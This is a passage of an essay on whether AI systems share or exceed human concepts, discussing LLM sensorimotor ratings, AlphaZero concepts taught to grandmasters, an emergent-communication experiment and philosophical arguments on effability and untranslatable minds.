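They compared the answers in three ways. The first was the rank correlation between the average human and model ratings for each feature, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hands and arms. It was also only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, so lower correlations are not limited to the senses.

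This is partly because people disagree about excitement too. The second comparison accounted for this by testing whether a model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which Xu and colleagues found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
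| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third comparison concerned how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance also count. The researchers treated each word's ratings as a point in space and checked whether words that were close together for people were also close together for the models. The match was best for general features. The OpenAI models did worse on the senses and worst on actions, while Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and actions. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for concreteness, so they were not just due to the models having more trouble with concrete words.

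Xu and colleagues suggest either that people seldom write about their movements or that concepts of action depend more on having a body. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The first would make such concepts hard to learn from the available text, but only the second would support the idea that text cannot convey them.

### Did images help?

According to the information Xu and colleagues could find, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. If images made the difference, the newer models should have improved most on features connected with sight. The researchers used the human ratings to measure how strongly each feature was connected with sight. For example, things that people rate as easy to picture also tend to score high on vision, whereas taste scores are almost unrelated to vision scores.

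The prediction held. A feature's connection with vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent in how much Gemini improved on PaLM. GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at rating touch, perhaps because an object's appearance gives some information about how it feels.

These pairs of models differed in many other ways, including their size and the rest of their training, and the companies have not published the details. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model that works only with text, and found that its ratings matched people's about as well as GPT-4's did. If a better text model can reach the same level, images may be one way to improve the ratings but not the only one.

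Later work points in the same direction. Researchers have found that larger models, when asked directly about sensory and other features, give answers closer to people's judgments. They also found activity inside the networks that corresponds to the category "sensorimotor". But when the models produced words freely, they used these features in a less human-like way, even though they had the information.

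### What a rating can show

Agreement in ratings is weak evidence about whether a system's language can express a concept. If a model outputs the claim that people experience flowers mostly with their feet, it is wrong about people, but it has represented flowers, feet and experience well enough to make a false claim about them. The card program could not make a mistake about "the same colour as the last one", because it could not form a hypothesis about it. A low correlation across thousands of words shows that what a model has learned about the senses is inaccurate. More or better data might correct this without changing what the model can represent.

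High agreement, on the other hand, does not show that a system has the concept in any sense that interests Jackson. Mary could have matched human ratings before she left her room. This is especially clear in Xu and colleagues' study, where the changed instructions had the models predict what people would say. Human ratings of words are also freely available online, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data.

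Showing that a gap in a model's concepts limits how well it can perform requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers would have to find a task that people do using the concept and test whether the model fails even when given the relevant input. A text-only model can't sort tomatoes by sight, but this doesn't show that it lacks the concept of red, since a person with closed eyes can't do it either. A test of that concept should give the model information about the tomatoes' colour in a form it can process.

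In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave text-only models a few examples that paired colour names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light, then asked them to name the colours that other codes represented. Small models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the pattern, including to some colours that were not among the examples. It could also do this with spatial terms in a grid made of text. After a few examples of "left", it could identify "right".

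A model that had only memorised sentences about colours should not be able to do this. To get from one colour to another, it needs some knowledge of how the colours relate and a way to connect that knowledge to a new kind of input. Mary needs the same sort of learning when she first looks around outside her room, though this doesn't address the question of what red is like. The number of examples a model needs also indicates how much of a concept it had already learned from text. If a robot controlled by a language model can connect "grasp" with its own movements after a few attempts, the model had learned most of the concept from text. It had learned very little if the robot needs as many attempts as one whose model has never been trained on text.

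## Chess concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked

Comparing a language model's ratings with people's treats human concepts as the standard, and so does Demski's first premise, though the premise sets only a minimum. An AI may also have concepts that people lack. The best-documented candidates come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person.

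*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported finding many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible moves and replies. The search produces one line of play that the program prefers and many that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference, and that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Such a direction is a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and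 adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They looked for the v with the smallest total weight (ignoring minus signs) for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the total small sets most of the weights to zero, so v contains little beyond what separates the two lines. To concentrate on advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

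Many of the resulting directions represented well-known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice, first by teachability. They collected other positions that fitted the same direction v and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the full program's move in fewer than 20 per cent of such positions. A concept was teachable if this student improved on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In the examples they report, the student learned more from these positions than from random ones, and 50 passes through a small set of them brought it to a level that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach. It also improved more when tested on random positions, so it may have learned something broader than the concept.

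The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activation in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector, v, from each set of patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

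This filter compares games rather than players, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it. The researchers therefore had to test grandmasters to find out whether they lacked these ideas.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to find the best continuation in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

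| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent).

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, though the detour seems to waste time. White can then give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues described the concept only loosely and admitted that it isn't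 clear exactly what its example positions have in common.

The evidence comes from only 13 concepts. The grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about once in 18 tries. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for any set of whole-number changes that fits their totals. With an error that large, the gain might still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper suggests.

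The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but the grandmasters may have improved through practice, or because the solutions taught them to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but argue that players at this level always look for such moves. They could have shown a second group AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as they did with the student program. Without that comparison, we can conclude that these four players probably got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but not that they learned the particular concepts.

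In either case, the study is not evidence of a representational gap in human thought. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts from four worked examples of each, human minds could already represent them. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues likewise describes the new knowledge as not beyond human grasp. This conclusion applies at most to the concepts they tested. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to simple directions in the network, and it discards any that an earlier version of AlphaZero cannot learn quickly, so it may miss the concepts people would find hardest.

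AI systems may also be more likely to develop strange concepts in chess than in most other domains. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that advanced AI systems are likely to develop unfamiliar concepts in theoretical science and specialised activities, where people also keep inventing new ones. It argues that their concepts of everyday things, such as dogs and chairs, will probably differ much less from ours, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use.

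### Two agents with their own code

An AI's concepts might also be foreign to us because of their form. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Di Zhang (2026) claims to have evidence that some artificial systems think best in a format unlike language, which would challenge the language of thought hypothesis.

Zhang trained pairs of small neural networks to meet on a 5 × 5 grid. The two agents start in fixed corners, and a treasure appears on a random square. They succeed when both are on that square at once. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and at every step it sends its partner one of four symbols. Some pairs learned when to send each symbol. Others had to follow a fixed rule in which the symbol gave the direction from the sender to the treasure. After 400 practice rounds, Zhang measured the average number of steps per round over the next 100 rounds.

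Pairs that used their own code needed 28.7 steps, while pairs that used the fixed code needed 43.2, or 50.5 per cent more. In the paper's conclusion, Zhang writes that the agents' own code took 50.5 per cent fewer steps, but the correct figure is about a third fewer. Zhang attributes the difference to the agents having to translate their native way of processing information into a foreign symbolic format.

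Zhang imagines agents that develop a code and then have to give it up, but the experiment did not measure the effect of such a change, because each pair used the same kind of code throughout. The task also doesn't require messages, since each agent can see the treasure and could walk there and wait. No square is more than eight moves from a corner, so a pair that did this would finish in about eight steps, plus a few for the random moves added by the training method. Both groups were still far from mastering the task, and the difference between them may show only which type of input slowed a small network's learning more. Zhang also reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the symbols in the agents' own code, which can't be right because a choice among four symbols can carry at most two bits.

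Even a sound result of this type would be weak evidence for or against the language of thought hypothesis, which concerns the format in which a mind thinks. Zhang varied the messages that passed between two networks. Two people who thought in mentalese might also do badly if they had to coordinate using somebody else's four-word code. The fixed code was also not much like a language, since its symbols had no parts and no rules for combining them. Zhang acknowledges that the code was simplistic and proposes a test with a richer one.

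The agents' own code can also be translated, although Zhang calls it incommensurable with human language. An agent's choice of symbol depends on its position, the treasure's position and perhaps the last symbol it received, which gives at most 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 cases. A table of how often the agent sends each symbol in each case would describe the code completely.

### Can language express every thought?

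Such a table would be impractical for larger systems, and it is less obvious that people could express everything those systems represent. In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed the principle of *effability*, which holds that every thought can be expressed by some sentence in any natural language. Katz held that people who can't find the words are failing to use the full capacity of their language. Fraissler examines John Searle's similar principle that whatever a person can think, she can also say.

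Harnad (2024), in *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, points out that nobody could prove effability but one counterexample would refute it, and he believes every attempt to find one has failed. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, is less confident. He discusses linguists' cases against Katz's related claim that anything you can say in one language can be translated into any other without loss of meaning. He thinks these cases are very damaging to the claim as Katz worded it, but that a slightly weaker principle might survive.

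Human languages can't settle how general an AI's internal language must be, because all their speakers have similar brains. Katz's principle has no bearing on AlphaZero's thoughts if it covers only human ones, and it faces a simple objection if it covers every possible thought. A language has only as many sentences as there are natural numbers, and there are more real numbers than natural numbers, so it can't state a separate truth about each real number. A defender might reply that words like "this" express different thoughts in different situations. An AI that stores its beliefs as finite strings of symbols has the same shortage, so the objection doesn't show that such an AI has an advantage over people.

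Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, distinguishes two reasons people might be unable to think or state a fact. The first is that the fact is too long, and his example is the complete list of distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and reading them out at one per second would take more than 10⁴⁰ years. But each distance is easy to state, so a person with unlimited time and memory could state them all. A *completely* ineffable fact would be one that people could not think or state even with unlimited time and memory.

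Hofweber argues that there are completely ineffable facts if we accept a common assumption, roughly that facts form a domain that exists independently of how we talk. He thinks there is good though inconclusive reason to reject this assumption, and that if it is false, no facts are completely ineffable. Either way, the idea of an ineffable fact isn't contradictory, because one can say true things about a fact, including that nobody can state it, without stating it.

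### Minds that we could not interpret

Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that we cannot make sense of the idea of an untranslatable language. To interpret a stranger, we have to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, and we can begin only by assuming that she is right about most things. If we could translate nothing she said, we would have no reason to think she was speaking a language. If we could translate most of it, we would have to interpret the rest against that shared background, and could usually describe any remaining difference as one of opinion rather than concepts.

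Researchers can attribute unfamiliar concepts to AlphaZero partly because it shares a board, rules and many ordinary chess concepts with human players. But they didn't have to translate those unfamiliar concepts to find evidence of them, because AlphaZero wins, sometimes with moves that the best human players reject. Success at a shared task can therefore show that a system represents something important before anyone can say what that is.

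Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson's conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a population whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They have a language, but they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suspected that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, another could use Davidson's argument to claim that the suspicion made no sense, and would be wrong. Some other minds may likewise grasp truths that we can't. Nagel had suggested in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that there are facts people could never represent even if the species lasted forever, such as how the world seems to an animal that navigates by echoes.

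In 1989, Colin McGinn made the idea more precise by calling a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead to a grasp of that property. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people will never understand it, though a differently built mind might do so easily. We can't observe how the brain produces experience, because introspection shows us only our experiences and our senses show us only the brain's parts. McGinn argued that reasoning from either source leads only to more concepts of the same type.

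People can reason further beyond what they perceive than this argument allows. Physicists use mathematics to reason about curved spacetime, which nobody can picture. Dennett also objected that a monkey, unlike a person, doesn't understand the questions it can't answer. Hofweber notes that it isn't clear whether McGinn means a limit on what we can represent or on what we can understand. The phrase "the property of the brain that explains consciousness" already refers to the property, if it exists. If McGinn means a limit on understanding, our language can represent the property, but we lack a theory of it.

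The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He reasons that a brain with enough external memory can carry out any computation, so another mind can surpass ours only in speed and memory, and we can make up the difference with computers. He thinks that believing in something we could never explain amounts to believing in the supernatural.

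Deutsch's argument requires that anyone who can carry out a computation can also understand it. A person with pencil and paper could calculate AlphaZero's evaluation of a chess position. This would take more than a billion multiplications, or over 30 years at one per second, and she would get the right number without knowing why the position was good. Deutsch could reply that understanding is also a computation, so a universal mind can carry it out too. But if she does this on paper, she might be simulating a mind that understands chess without understanding it any better herself.

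### An explanation nobody could follow

Commenters on the LessWrong post *AI risk* argued about whether a superintelligent AI could explain its goals and concepts to people. Shmi compared the gap to the one between people and chimpanzees. An amoeba can't understand a fish, a fish can't understand a chimpanzee, and a chimpanzee can't understand a person, so Shmi asked why the series should end with us. Another commenter, pragmatist, pointed out that fish can explain nothing to amoebas, but people can convey some simple wishes to dogs. If this ability grows with intelligence, a superintelligence might be very good at explaining itself to us.

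An anonymous commenter offered a proof that no AI could acquire an untranslatable language. Suppose the AI learns English first, and a later part of its language can't be translated into English. It would have had to learn that part through what it could already express, which would amount to a translation. This is close to Fodor's 1975 argument and has the same weakness. As Armok_GoB replied, people often introduce a new word by pointing to a pattern in the world instead of defining it, as a child does with her first kangaroo. An AI could do this with patterns that only its instruments detect, though people could presumably build the same instruments.

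EHeller and Armok_GoB disagreed about whether length limits what people can understand. EHeller believed that human language can describe anything explainable, and that people can use paper for whatever they can't remember. Armok_GoB accepted that human language can encode anything but denied that a person can understand everything it encodes, such as the complete code of an operating system written in ones and zeros. EHeller answered that one could convert the code into a readable programming language. That works for an operating system because people originally wrote it in small, meaningful pieces.

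The_Duck then described a case where this would not help: a concept that takes 100,000 pages of English to state, has no shorter formulation, and can't be divided into parts that make sense separately. Someone could read it in less than a year of full-time work, but if each page makes sense only to a reader who has most of the others in mind, they could finish without understanding any of it. Abbreviations let Rule and Piantadosi's five-symbol thinker handle longer concepts, but they need parts worth naming.

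Some descriptions can't be shortened. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The rest are mostly random noise that nobody would want to understand. It is an open question whether any *useful* concepts have descriptions that are both long and impossible to shorten. The concepts that Schut and colleagues tested don't seem to, if the grandmasters learned them from a few examples, but the grandmasters also drew on a lifetime of chess.

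### If both minds are universal

Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are Turing-universal. If they are right and the AI is also Turing-universal, each can use an interpreter to translate any program the other runs, as in the invariance theorem. Each could then represent any of the other's concepts that are computations, and Shmi's comparison with chimpanzees would fail unless chimpanzees are universal too.

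The guarantee is weak, however, because the interpreter may be longer than a person could read in a lifetime. The AI's concept would then be definable for her, but she might never be able to use it. Universality also doesn't guarantee contact with the things a concept is about, or the experience that Mary lacked in her room.

An explanation can still partly succeed. In the same thread, TheOtherDave proposed a practical test in which an AI describes several possible futures and a person tries to rank them as the AI would. If she ranks them better after hearing the AI's explanation, she has learned something from it, even if she can't follow all of it. The grandmasters took much the same test when they tried to find AlphaZero's moves. After the lesson, they chose its move in 47 per cent of the new puzzles, which is consistent with a partial grasp of its ideas.
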